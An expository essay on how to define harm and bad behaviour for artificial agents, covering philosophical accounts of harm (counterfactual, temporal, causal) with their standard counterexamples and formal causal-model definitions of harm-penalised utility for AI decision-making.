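# Defining Harm and Bad Behaviour for Artificial Agents

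## Why "do no harm" does not tell a machine what to avoid

An artificial agent is a software system or robot that selects actions in pursuit of a task, whether or not it has a mind or bears moral responsibility. Examples include self-driving cars, surgical robots, assistants that book travel or write code, and programs that read medical scans and recommend treatment. The people who build, test and regulate these systems need to say what counts as bad behaviour, and the usual answer is behaviour that causes harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) counts more than 25 references to "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act. Stakeholders had told the Commission that defining "harm" was important.

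An invented case in the same paper shows why the request was reasonable. A hospital uses a system that classifies MRI images of the brain and, where it finds a tumour, decides whether to recommend surgery. The system is more accurate overall than human doctors, but it sometimes misses a tumour that a surgeon could have removed, and one patient with such a tumour goes without surgery and dies. The family and the hospital agree on these facts, and also that the patient would probably be alive if a human had made the diagnosis. The family therefore says the patient was harmed. The hospital answers that using the system is the best policy available to it, so the death should be compared only with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy.

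The two sides disagree about the baseline, which is the state, action or level of well-being against which one compares what actually happened, so re-examining the scan or the code will not settle the dispute. The family's baseline is a human diagnosis, while the hospital's is the range of results that its policy delivers. Both choices are defensible, but both have awkward consequences. If the hospital is right, it is hard to see how a single error by a good enough system could ever harm anybody. If the family is right, and the baseline is whatever the other diagnostician would have found, then a hospital that went back to doctors would harm every patient whose tumour only the system would have caught. There would presumably be more of these patients than patients whose tumour only a doctor would have caught. Beckers and colleagues make the baseline an explicit quantity in their formal definition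 of harm and leave its value open to argument.

### What people add to the rule

Doctors have long worked with "do no harm" without a formal definition. Beckers and colleagues argue that machines need one because human agents bring an informal understanding of harm to their decisions and autonomous systems do not. A nurse who hears the rule knows, without being told, that it allows her to give injections and does not require her to prevent accidents in strangers' homes.

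Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, the best-known version of the rule for machines, appeared in a 1942 short story. It forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The philosopher James Moor points out in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* that robots under this law might have to roam the world looking for harm to prevent, and that a robot assistant might keep interfering with its owner's plans, since most plans carry some risk. In Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot", the builders cut the clause about inaction because their robots keep destroying themselves trying to rescue people from radiation that poses no real danger. But a robot without the clause could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it could catch the weight, and then let it fall.

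Medical ethics has separate names for the two halves of the First Law. Nonmaleficence is the duty not to cause harm, and beneficence is the duty to give aid. *Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) argues that Asimov's wording blurs the two. It proposes nonmaleficence as the first step for healthcare robots, though it expects a full ethics for robots to contain more. Even this first step needs much more detail before a designer can apply it. A surgical robot that leaves a sponge inside a patient could be described as merely failing to act, but Hutler and colleagues count it as causing the infection that follows, because removing the sponge was part of the robot's task. The designer therefore has to define what they call a sphere of responsibility for each machine. An eldercare robot that cannot climb stairs has no duty to prevent a fall on the second floor,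 but it may have a duty to phone for help if it can detect one.

"Do no harm" also leaves open which effects count as harm. Hutler and colleagues hold that a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps someone's toe does no harm, while a shop-cleaning robot that knocks away an old person's walking frame may do serious harm. They also want a robot surgeon to accept a clean incision and avoid nicking an artery, which is plainly right, but within one paragraph they call the incision "an acceptable harm" and then "not a harm". A human reader understands the point either way, but a programmer has to choose one description. If the incision is a harm, the robot needs a further rule about which harms it may inflict. If it is not, the definition of harm has to refer to the purpose of the cut, and the robot has to recognise that purpose.

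The contrast between people and machines is less stark than it was in 2022, because a language model learns the everyday use of "harm" from text people have written and can tell surgery from a stabbing. But the family and the hospital also share that everyday use, and they still disagreed.

How much of the concept a machine has to contain depends on the kind of machine. Moor distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent:

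- An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Even a digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine that checks the balance and caps the daily withdrawal is one.
- An *explicit ethical agent* identifies and processes ethical information about varied situations and works out what to do when principles conflict. Asimov's robots belong here.
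- A *full ethical agent* makes ethical judgements and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

The designers of a cash machine decided in advance what it should prevent, so the machine needs no notion of harm. Designers cannot do this for an explicit agent, because it is built for situations nobody listed. Moor thinks explicit agents are the right target for research, and that this work can continue without settling whether machines could become full agents. Defining harm does not require settling that question either. One can ask whether the scan-reading system harmed the patient without assuming that the system can be blamed.

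### Four ways to define a word

Someone has to supply for the machine what the nurse supplies for herself, so it is natural to ask for a definition. But people mean different things by the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes several kinds, each with its own standard of success.

A lexicographer who defines "cool" reports how speakers use the word, and is wrong if they use it differently, while a chemist who defines gold investigates the metal itself. John Locke used gold to illustrate this distinction. For him, the name "gold" stands for the idea of a yellow, heavy, malleable body, but what gold is lies in the hidden constitution on which those qualities depend. A stipulative definition sets what a word will mean, so it cannot be wrong about what the word already meant. The encyclopedia's example defines a "raimex" as a rational, imaginative,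 experiencing being, so we know that raimexes are rational without examining any.

The physicist P. W. Bridgman wanted definitions to give a measurement procedure. In 1927 he wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", a claim that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) calls drastic. On this view, temperature is whatever one gets by following the steps for using a thermometer. A company that defines a harmful answer as one its raters flag has given this kind of definition, so it can no longer use the word "harmful" to ask whether the raters flag the right answers.

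Proposed definitions often combine reporting how a word is used with stipulating what it will mean. Rudolf Carnap called this explication. The person writing the definition keeps the word's central uses, decides the unclear ones, and checks whether the result serves its purpose. Anyone who defines harm for a machine will probably have to do this, because ordinary usage is too loose to program and a purely stipulated definition would have no claim to be about harm. The danger lies in how they decide the unclear uses.

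Some decisions of this kind don't affect anyone's guilt or compensation. In *SI unit*, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) defines the metre by setting the speed of light in vacuum at exactly 299,792,458 metres per second. A metre is therefore the distance that light travels in vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. If the bureau had chosen a different number, every measurement in metres would have changed by the same factor, and a sofa that fits through a door would still fit.

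Now suppose that the hospital stipulates a definition too. Its policy document defines harm as an outcome worse than any that its approved diagnostic procedure could produce, so the missed tumour no longer counts as a harm. The family's lawyer could as easily define harm as an outcome worse than a competent doctor would have achieved, and the missed tumour would count again. Each side can win the case by choosing a definition, without disputing any facts, because "harm" keeps its force when its boundaries change. Charles Stevenson called this "persuasive definition" in 1938, in a passage that ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* reproduces. The definer makes the descriptive meaning of a familiar, emotionally loaded word more precise without changing its emotional charge, and so redirects people's attitudes. Stevenson adds that people can do this unconsciously, so the hospital may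 not be acting in bad faith.

A rough test for a loaded stipulation is to replace the old word with a made-up term. If the hospital called its category "policy shortfall", the family could agree that the death was not a policy shortfall and still properly ask whether the machine had harmed the patient. Physicists, by contrast, could rename the metre without losing anything important.

### Harm and its neighbours

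Part of the confusion about harmful machines comes from using one word for five different problems. A machine, or the people who deploy it, can do *harm*, which for now can mean making things go worse for someone. They can do *wrong* by violating a claim that someone has on them. They can do *damage* by impairing an object. The machine can also *malfunction*, by failing to do what its designers built it to do, or *disobey*, by not following an order or by doing something it was ordered not to do. Each of these can happen alone, but they often happen together, as when a faulty delivery robot ignores a stop command and runs over a child and her bicycle.

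Harm can occur without bad behaviour. In a case adapted from Beckers and colleagues, with a prescribing system in place of their doctor, the system correctly recommends the standard medicine, but the patient has a very rare allergic reaction far worse than the original complaint. The patient is harmed, although nobody acted wrongly and the software worked as designed. Similarly, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg points out that an earthquake or a plague can cause enormous harm in the ordinary sense of the word, although lawyers usually reserve the term for cases in which some person invades another's interest.

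A wrong without harm is harder to picture. *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* (Healey, 2017) quotes the standard example, which comes from the philosopher Arthur Ripstein. While you are out, a stranger lets himself into your home without damaging the lock, naps in your bed in lint-free pyjamas, and makes sure that everything is clean. You are no worse off, but he has still wronged you. Suppose instead that the intruder is a small robot, whose owner has ordered it to unlock your door, sit in your hall for an hour and leave no trace. The robot works perfectly and obeys its orders. Its owner has still wronged you, and it would be odd to explain that wrong by any setback to you.

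A demolition robot that flattens an empty shed at the owner's request does damage but nothing else on the list. Moor's "Goodman agent", a program that compares dates but stores only the last two digits of the year, malfunctions after 1999 by treating later dates as earlier ones. If it runs on an old computer whose output nobody reads, it attempts its task and gets the answer wrong without harming or wronging anyone. (The program also executes its code exactly as written, so even "malfunction" needs a standard, in this case what the programmers meant the code to do.) The robot Robby in the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet* is an example of disobedience on its own. He must follow human commands but cannot kill a human, even under orders, so if someone commands him to kill, he disobeys while working just as he should.

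These distinctions help with the case of the missed tumour. The hospital's best argument, that it followed the most accurate policy available, is a good defence against the charge of wrongdoing but a much weaker reason to deny harm. The prescribing system also followed good policy, and its patient was still harmed. So the hospital might do better to admit the harm but argue that it did nothing wrong. If an insurer or regulator attaches consequences to the word "harm" by itself, however, the hospital may have reason to deny the harm, and the dispute over the baseline returns.

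The rule leaves open both the baseline and what it means for someone to be worse off. The second depends on what well-being is, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it. Theories differ on whether it consists of pleasure, satisfied preferences or a list of goods. An eldercare robot that hides the whisky from a competent 85-year-old may lengthen his life while frustrating his preferences and making his evenings less pleasant. Whether it has harmed him depends partly on which theory is right.

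The word "someone" also needs defining. An instruction to avoid harm must specify which beings are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count morally in their own right. Hutler and colleagues extend the duty to humans "as well as other relevant creatures", which leaves open which creatures are relevant. In Asimov's example of how this could go wrong, robots on the planet Solaria learn that only people who speak with a Solarian accent are human, so they can kill foreigners without breaking the First Law.

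A machine could not act on a definition that left all these blanks unfilled, but filling them by decree could do to the rest of us what the hospital's policy document did to the family. The question is whether anyone can define harm, or bad behaviour more broadly, precisely enough to guide and judge an artificial agent without having the definition settle the dispute in advance.

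## Harm as being made worse off

The family of the patient with the missed tumour compared what happened with what would have happened if a human had read the scan. Most people reason about harm this way. The principle behind it, which philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, is that an event harms someone if and only if that person would have been better off had it not occurred.

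Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, makes the principle exact using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have gone. Let A be how well off a person is as a result of some event. Let B be how well off the same person is in the closest possible world (the one most similar to the actual world) where the event does not occur. The event harms the person overall if and only if B is greater than A. If a bus hits Robin, the closest world without the collision is presumably one where the bus passes and he walks home. A world where he also finds a fortune on the pavement is less similar to the actual world, so it is not used to measure how much the collision harmed him.

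This account is appealing partly because nobody chooses the baseline. Once two sides agree which event they are asking about, the baseline is whatever would have happened without it, which is a question of fact, though often a hard one. If the system had flagged the tumour, the patient would have had surgery and probably lived, so the failure to flag it harmed the patient, however good the hospital's policy was. The account also explains why a painless killing harms its victim, who loses a future, and it applies to earthquakes as well as assaults. A and B can measure well-being under any theory of what well-being is. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, reports that philosophers commonly regard this sort of account as the most promising, though he thinks the usual version needs repair.

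### What the definition has to cover

The counterfactual account concerns extrinsic harm. An event harms someone extrinsically if it is bad for them because of its effects, as losing a job usually is, and intrinsically if it is bad for them in itself, as pain is. The account would fail if it were extended to intrinsic harm because, as Johansson and Risberg point out in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, a painful experience would then be intrinsically harmless whenever the person would otherwise have been in worse pain.

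An event can also harm someone in one respect (philosophers write "pro tanto") without harming them overall. A life-saving operation harms the patient in that it is painful and invasive, but benefits them on balance. The programmer of the robot surgeon can therefore consistently say that the incision is a harm in one respect and that the operation as a whole is not a harm. Hanna adds that the harm in one respect is still a reason to use a less invasive treatment if one works equally well.

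Ben Bradley's "Doing Away with Harm" (2012), the paper to which much of the later debate responds, proposes seven criteria for a good definition. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, sets them out:

- *Extensional adequacy*: the definition fits the data, finding harm where there evidently is some and none where there evidently is none.
- *Ontological neutrality*: beings of different sorts, and not only healthy adult humans, can cause harm and suffer it.
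- *Amorality*: the definition does not presuppose that harming is wrong.
- *Unity*: it identifies what all harms have in common, and does more than list them.
- *Axiological neutrality*: it does not presuppose any particular theory of well-being.
- *Prudential importance*: harm comes out as something worth caring about when one thinks about one's own good.
- *Normative importance*: harm comes out as the sort of thing that a moral rule could sensibly forbid.

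Rabenberg accepts the first five but is wary of the other two. If harm must always matter a good deal, minor harms do not count as harms. If moral rules must strongly forbid harm, it is hard to see how the definition can stay amoral. Amorality and axiological neutrality matter most for defining harm without building the disputed verdict into the definition. The counterfactual account seems to satisfy both, but Bradley's main complaint is that it does not fit the data.

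### Batman's heart attack

In Bradley's first case, Batman has a fatal heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Without the heart attack, he would have lived only until the cannonball hit him a moment later. Apart from any difference in pain, he would have been no better off, so B is not greater than A and, on this account, the heart attack did not harm him. The cannonball did not harm him either, because he was already dead when it arrived. Batman has lost the rest of his life, yet apparently no event has harmed him. Neil Feit, who defends the account, calls such results "disastrous". Philosophers call this preemption, because one event brings about a bad outcome that another event would otherwise have brought about.

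Justin Klocksiem, in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, answers that the heart attack harmed Batman in one respect but not overall. This answer has some merit, since Batman would have had little reason to care which death he got if he had known he was about to die either way. Bradley grants this point. Hanna supports Klocksiem's answer but thinks it is incomplete. The heart attack seems harmful because it killed Batman, not merely because it hurt, yet it did not deprive him of any future, since the cannonball would have killed him anyway.

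Hanna fills the gap with Feit's idea of plural harm, on which several events can together harm someone even if none of them does so alone. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same instant, and either bullet would have killed him painlessly. He would still have died if only one shot had been fired, but he would have lived if neither had, so the shots together harm him. In the same way, the heart attack and the events that sent the cannonball towards Batman together deprived him of his future, and Hanna counts the heart attack as harmful in one respect because it belongs to that group. Feit needs a rule that keeps unrelated events out of such groups, and Hanna thinks Feit has a good one.

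A case by Alastair Norcross is harder to deal with. A man named Knight, furious at a philosopher named Phil, chokes him. If Knight had not applied what he learned in anger management classes, he would have dismembered Phil. Phil's well-being might be 100 if Knight leaves him alone, 60 if Knight chokes him and 10 if Knight dismembers him. The account compares 60 with 10, so the choking counts as a benefit to Phil. Bradley observes that an attacker could then make his violence beneficial just by becoming someone who would otherwise have done much worse. Feit's account has the same result, according to Hanna.

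Appealing to harm in one respect does not always help. In a variant by Johansson and Risberg, the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes, and would otherwise have sprayed both. Batman would not have been better off in any respect without that attack, so on the most natural counterfactual reading, the Joker did not harm him even in one respect.

Hanna's own repair treats free acts differently from mere events. For a free act, he compares the outcome with the closest world in which the agent does not freely perform an act *of that type*, sorting acts into types by the agent's fundamental intentions. Knight intended both to restrain himself and to hurt Phil, but the wish to hurt Phil explains both what he did and what he would otherwise have done. The right comparison is therefore with a world where Knight does not try to hurt Phil. That world scores 100, so the choking harmed him.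 Hanna accepts that the choking would have been a benefit overall if Knight had lost control and could avoid dismembering Phil only by choking him.

Immerman objects by imagining a Knight who believes that beating people with a baseball bat improves their character. If this Knight had not been trying to hurt Phil, he would have beaten him with the bat to help him, which would have been worse for Phil than the choking. On Hanna's comparison, the choking is then harmless again. Hanna's repair also makes harm depend on the attacker's mind. If a faulty security robot without free will did what Knight did, Hanna's principle for free acts would not apply, and the original account would again count the choking as a benefit.

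Immerman proposes a simpler baseline, on which you harm someone if and only if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing. Knight could have left Phil in peace, so the choking harmed him whatever Knight would otherwise have done. The proposal also corrects the standard account's opposite error of finding harm where there is none. Suppose you cheer up a sad friend with kind words, but would otherwise have taken her out for a meal, which would have cheered her up more. The standard account implies that your words harmed her, but Immerman's does not, because she would have been sadder if you had done nothing.

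Johansson and Risberg (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, reply with cases in which someone does two things at once. Alexander kicks Brian hard while singing him a nice song, and would have kicked him even without singing. If the kick lowers Brian's well-being by 10 units and the song raises it by 6, Brian ends up at minus 4. He would have been at zero if Alexander had done nothing, so on Immerman's account the *singing* harmed him. In a second case, the kick lowers Brian's well-being by 6, the song raises it by 10, and Alexander would have sung even without kicking. Brian ends up at plus 4, which is better than zero, so the account implies that the kick was harmless. Both results are absurd. The standard account avoids them because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the act in question, leaving the other act in place.

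One could instead judge an act by how the victim would have fared if the agent had performed that act and no other. Johansson and Risberg object with an example of two chemicals that give enormous pleasure together but enormous pain separately. By this test, someone who injects both harms the recipient twice, even though the recipient feels enormous pleasure. Johansson and Risberg say the standard account does better on these cases, but they reject it too, partly because of preemption. Nobody in this exchange has found a baseline that both sides accept.

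### The golf clubs

The account fails to classify some harms as harms in cases of preemption, and Bradley's second case seems to show that it also classifies some harmless acts as harms. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have been happy to have them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep the clubs for himself. If Batman had not kept them, he would have given them to Robin, and Robin would have been better off. The account therefore implies that Batman has harmed Robin. Bradley finds this implausible, because merely failing to benefit people does not harm them.

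Klocksiem tries to avoid the result by examining which world is closest. In his version, Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then keeps it. Archie's change of mind suggests that he was never very likely to give the hat away, so the closest world where he does not change his mind may still be one where Jughead gets no hat. More generally, Klocksiem thinks that we see a harm when it took an intervention to stop someone from being better off, and a mere failure to benefit when it would have taken an intervention to make them better off. Hanna replies that which world is closest depends on why Archie changed his mind. If a fashion critic mocked the hat and Archie lost his nerve, the world where he ignores the critic and gives the hat away is quite close.

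Hanna would rather accept that Batman harmed Robin. He argues that the Joker harmed Robin by preventing him from getting the clubs. The Joker did this only by getting Batman to change his mind, so Batman's change of mind affected Robin in the same way, and if the Joker harmed Robin, Batman did too. The harm was small, and Batman didn't necessarily do anything wrong. Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they are more willing to call an act harmful when they disapprove of it, and they disapprove of the Joker. Anyone still unconvinced could count only losses above a certain size as harms. This would exclude the golf clubs, but not a large sum of money that Batman had intended to give.

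This argument is persuasive about Batman and the Joker, but it leaves open what to say about people who never consider helping. Hanna points out that the account applies to events, and that failing to do something is not obviously an event. In *Harm*, de Villiers-Botha (2018) gives an example in which Batman comes across Robin drowning, it does not occur to him to help, and Robin drowns. On this account, Batman has not harmed Robin, because he made no decision. If he were slightly kinder, and thought about a rescue but decided against it, the account could count that decision as harmful. It therefore implies that the less regard people have for others, the fewer harms they do. Similarly, the account could count an eldercare robot as doing harm if it considers phoning for help and decides against it, but not if it never represents that option.

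De Villiers-Botha also doubts that the account is as neutral about well-being as its supporters think. In her view, the golf clubs and heart attack examples are problems for the account because people rely on unstated ideas about well-being when they judge whether someone has suffered harm. If she is right, the account cannot be axiologically neutral and also match those judgements.

Johansson and Risberg think it is unclear whether Batman harms Robin when he decides to keep the clubs, and that one may reasonably suspend judgement. A case from Erik Carlson worries them more because it bears on what an agent should do. Batman must press one of four buttons. The first would leave him very well off, the second slightly less well off, the third very badly off and the fourth worse still. If he pressed the second, he would otherwise have pressed the first, and if he pressed the third, he would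 otherwise have pressed the fourth. The account implies that pressing the second button would harm him and pressing the third would not, yet nobody has any reason to prefer the third to the second. A machine told to avoid harm in this sense would rule out the second button and allow the third.

Klocksiem's further defence is that there may be no single way things would have gone otherwise. The relevant alternative depends partly on the conversation, so whether an event is harmful does too. Norcross holds a similar view, and concludes that harm cannot play a fundamental role in ethical theory. Johansson and Risberg reply that "harms" does not vary with context as "tall" does. Someone 190 centimetres tall is tall among office workers but not among basketball players, whereas a mosquito bite is still harmful when people are talking about deaths. Eggleston objects in *Some Acts Really Harm* that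 Norcross's view would let a speaker say that he truthfully called an act a harming yesterday, even though it was not one. In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025), Norcross agrees that some implications of his view are strange, but not that they are too strange to believe.

Contextualism would allow both the family and the hospital to be right, because "The system harmed the patient" could be true when the family says it and false when the hospital's lawyers say it. This is unhelpful, since a court would still have to decide which context applies.

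### The child who would not otherwise exist

The third case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A 14-year-old girl decides to have a child, and because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start in life. If she had waited several years, she could have given a child a better start, but it would have been a different child, from a different egg and sperm. Her actual child faces hardships but has a life worth living.

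On this account, the girl's decision harmed her child only if the child would have been better off in the closest world where she does not conceive now. But the child does not exist in that world. Some philosophers think a person who never exists has no level of well-being, which leaves nothing to compare with the child's actual life. Others put the level at zero, but a life worth living is above zero, so the child would not have been better off. Either way, the account implies that the decision did not harm the child. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem because the people in the two outcomes are not identical. It matters for any choice that affects who will be born.

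In *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating*, Bradley (2012) argues that one can harm or benefit someone by bringing them into existence. On the counterfactual account, however, creating someone harms them only if their life is worse than no life at all, so Parfit's child still would not count as harmed.

A defender of the account can accept the verdict more easily here than in the case of the choked philosopher. The stranger who napped in someone else's bed did wrong without making anyone worse off, and perhaps the girl's choice was also open to criticism on grounds other than harm. But the obvious criticism of her choice is that her child will have a hard time, which sounds very like a complaint about harm. Gardner (2014) looks for an answer to the non-identity problem that keeps harm at its centre. Johansson and Risberg describe a child who has a good life until a disease kills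 him at ten, and who owes both his existence and his disease to the person who created him. They are undecided about the case.

### Other ways to compare, and one that does not compare

If the trouble comes from imagining alternatives, one could compare people with their own past. On the temporal account, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they were before. Knight's choking is then a harm regardless of what he would have done instead, and Robin, who never had the golf clubs, is not harmed. But Johansson and Risberg describe a boy recovering from a long illness whose mother does not want him to get well, so she gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. He is no worse off than before, so on the temporal account the drug has not harmed him. Most philosophers regard counterexamples of this kind as fatal to the account. Unruh disagrees. *A Hybrid Account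 of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) argues that the temporal comparison is more plausible than the counterfactual one, though she thinks a full account needs to combine it with another view.

Seana Shiffrin rejects comparative accounts of harm. She thinks that preventing and relieving harm matters more, morally, than providing benefits of the same size, and that comparative accounts cannot explain why, because they treat harms and benefits as moves down and up the same scale. In her view, a harm is a condition that clashes severely with a person's will, whatever their condition was before or would have been otherwise. Rabenberg objects that mice probably have no wills but can certainly suffer harm. Conversely, a child ordered to stop playing in the mud may have her will thwarted without being harmed.

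If the view is widened so that any sufficiently bad state is a harm, it misclassifies other cases. A genius whose brain injury leaves her with average intelligence has been harmed, but she is not in a bad state, since most people are in it. Or suppose you have lost an arm, and an imperfect magician gives you a new one that aches and often falls asleep. The magician has given you a bad arm but has plainly not harmed you. Rabenberg concludes that one has to know something about how a state came about before calling it a harm, which seems right.

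On causal accounts, an event harms someone if it *causes* them to be in a bad state. If "bad" means bad in itself, a painless killing is usually harmless, since being dead is not bad in itself. A better version counts a state as bad if the person would have been better off without it. On this version, the person who created the sick child harmed him, because creating him caused him to have a disease without which he would have lived longer. *What it means for an event to harm* defends another version, which compares the victim's state with an earlier one.

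Carlson, Johansson and Risberg have criticised causal accounts at length. In an example from Johansson and Risberg, Batman is ill and a hundred fans are queuing to cure him, but only one may give him a pill. The first ninety-nine have pills that would leave him moderately well off. The last has an equally effective pill that tastes of strawberries, which would leave him slightly better off. The first fan cures him, which causes him to be moderately well off. In the nearest world where he is not moderately well off, he has had the strawberry pill and is better off. Causal accounts therefore imply that the first fan harmed him by curing him. A causal theorist might answer that in the nearest such world the first pill fails and Batman stays ill. Johansson and Risberg reply that one can fill in the details so that this is false, and that the answer relies on a strict view of counterfactuals which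 causal theorists have reason to avoid elsewhere. Other formal work handles preemption with causal models, which specify more exactly what depends on what.

Their own, much shorter definition is that to harm someone is to adversely affect their well-being. They do not analyse "adversely affect" further because they think people understand it well enough. A stock market crash can adversely affect the economy even if a different shock would otherwise have done as much damage, and by the same reasoning the Joker's tear gas adversely affects Batman. The definition gives the expected answer in nearly every case above, and when people are unsure whether there was harm, they are equally unsure whether there was an adverse effect.

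Johansson and Risberg concede that this definition is less informative than its rivals. Philosophers may reasonably accept that to avoid counterexamples, but it is a serious drawback for a programmer, who would have to work out what an adverse effect is. The counterfactual account at least specifies two quantities to estimate. Johansson and Risberg's definition would not settle the hospital's case either, because the hospital could deny that its policy adversely affected the patient as easily as it denied the harm.

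### Bradley's proposal to drop harm

Bradley responded to these failures more drastically, proposing that moral theory stop appealing to the notion of harm, which he called "a Frankensteinian jumble". He recommended that philosophers use other terms to state the reasons people have to avoid killing and hurting each other. He also thought that judgements about harm are unreliable data, because people are more likely to call an act harmful if they already think it wrong.

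His proposal would help in the case of the missed tumour. The family and the hospital already agree on the facts, so if they stopped using the word "harm", they could argue directly about what the hospital owes the family. But a regulator whose rules already attach penalties to "harm" would have to rewrite those rules or choose a baseline after all.

Johansson and Risberg think that Bradley's inference is weak, because the failure of every definition so far does not show that harm is a mix of unrelated things. In some of his counterexamples, such as the golf clubs, the account classifies too much as harm, and adding more kinds of harm would make that problem worse. If moral disapproval distorts people's judgements, a philosopher can discount the distorted ones, which makes a tidy definition easier to defend. *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) examines several claims, including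 that the concept is defective and that harm is morally insignificant, and concludes that none of them makes a good case for scepticism.

Philosophers still disagree about particular cases. Feit and Hanna think that Batman can harm Robin by deciding to keep the clubs, while Bradley thinks he does not. Gardner thinks that creating a person can harm them even if their life is good, which the philosopher David Boonin denies. In a survey of the field, *What Harm Means* (2026), Zhou finds significant disagreement about what counts as harm. Johansson and Risberg, writing with Carlson, have speculated that there may be no true theory of harm that is both neat and informative.

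## Formal definitions of harm written for machines

A programmer who wants a machine to weigh harm has to give it something to calculate, even in cases where a philosopher can suspend judgement. Two groups of computer scientists tried to supply this in 2022. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses the counterfactual comparative account to measure harm as the loss someone can expect from an action, compared with what a default action would have brought. Beckers and colleagues define harm as causing a person's well-being to fall below a default level. Both groups noticed that the cases troubling philosophers of harm closely resemble older puzzles about causation, and both used causal models, a tool from the study of causation.

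### How a causal model works

A causal model consists of variables and equations that show how each variable depends on others. In a model of a disease that kills half of untreated patients, one variable represents which drug the doctor gives, and another represents whether the patient survives. Other variables represent background facts that the model does not explain, such as whether the patient would survive without treatment. Given the drug and the background facts, the equations determine whether the patient lives. The modeller usually doesn't know the background facts, and so assigns them probabilities.

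An ordinary statistical model records which values tend to occur together. With a causal model, one can also work out the effect of an intervention. To find out what would happen if the doctor gave no drug, one replaces the equation for the doctor's choice with "no drug" and recalculates everything that depends on that choice.

A counterfactual about a particular patient takes more work to calculate. Suppose a patient took a drug and died, and his family asks whether he would have lived without it. One revises the probabilities of his background facts given that he died, changes the drug to "no drug", and recalculates with the revised probabilities. The result is an estimate of his own chance of surviving without the drug, rather than the survival rate of untreated patients in general.

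### Harm as loss against a default action

Suppose that a person in circumstances x receives action a and ends up with outcome y. Richens and colleagues define the harm as

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here ā is the default action and y* is an outcome it might have produced. U is the person's utility, a measure of how good the result is for them. P is the probability, calculated from the causal model, that this person would have got y* under the default, given what actually happened. The sum runs over every possible y*. The "max" term is the person's loss if the default would have been better for them, and zero otherwise, so a gain in one possible case cannot cancel a loss in another. Benefit has the same formula with the subtraction reversed. Averaging h over an action's possible outcomes gives its expected harm, which an agent can calculate before acting.

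Richens and colleagues' main example compares two drugs for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A cure-or-nothing drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A cure-or-kill drug cures 80% and kills 20% through an unpredictable allergic reaction. Both drugs have a survival rate of 80%, so a system that compares only survival rates has no basis for choosing between them. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour the cure-or-nothing drug because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

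The causal model for this example has three background facts about each patient, which Richens and colleagues assume are independent. Half of patients are robust, meaning they would recover untreated. Four in ten are resistant to the cure-or-nothing drug, and two in ten are allergic to the cure-or-kill drug. Survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, and the default is no treatment. Expected harm is therefore the probability that a patient dies with the drug but would have lived without it.

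A patient on the cure-or-nothing drug dies only if he is resistant and not robust, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. But a patient who is not robust would have died untreated too, so the expected harm is 0. A patient on the cure-or-kill drug dies if he is allergic, which has a probability of 0.2. Half of the allergic patients are robust and would have lived untreated, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. For every 100 patients, the results are:

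| | Cure-or-nothing drug | Cure-or-kill drug |
|---|---|---|
| Survive with the drug | 80 | 80 |
| Would survive untreated | 50 | 50 |
| Live because of the drug | 30 | 40 |
| Die because of the drug | 0 | 10 |

Both drugs have a net gain of 30 lives. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm always equals its gain in expected utility over the default. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore has no preference between one drug and another that saves one more patient but also kills one more.

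Their remedy is to replace the utility U with a harm-penalised utility, V = U − λh, where λ is the agent's degree of aversion to harm. If λ is 1, the cure-or-kill drug scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, while the cure-or-nothing drug still scores 0.8. In general, the agent accepts an extra unit of harm only in return for at least 1 + λ extra units of benefit.

Harm aversion is different from risk aversion. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 in the stock market. Her return follows a bell curve with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that adds exactly $10 to her return, whatever that turns out to be, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

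An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so if Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts a penalty for variance, multiplies the investment if the penalty is small and cancels it if the penalty is larger. It never makes the $10 trade, because the trade leaves Alice exposed to the market's ups and downs, and the assistant counts these against the trade even though the trade did not cause them. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant does make the trade, because it leaves Alice $10 better off in every case and so never harms her.

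But the assistant is "sufficiently" harm-averse only if λ, the weight it gives to harm, is above about 12. Below that, the harm-averse assistant also multiplies the investment by 20, because this adds $1,900 to Alice's expected return and only about $158 to expected harm. The formula distinguishes harm from bad luck, but someone still has to choose λ.

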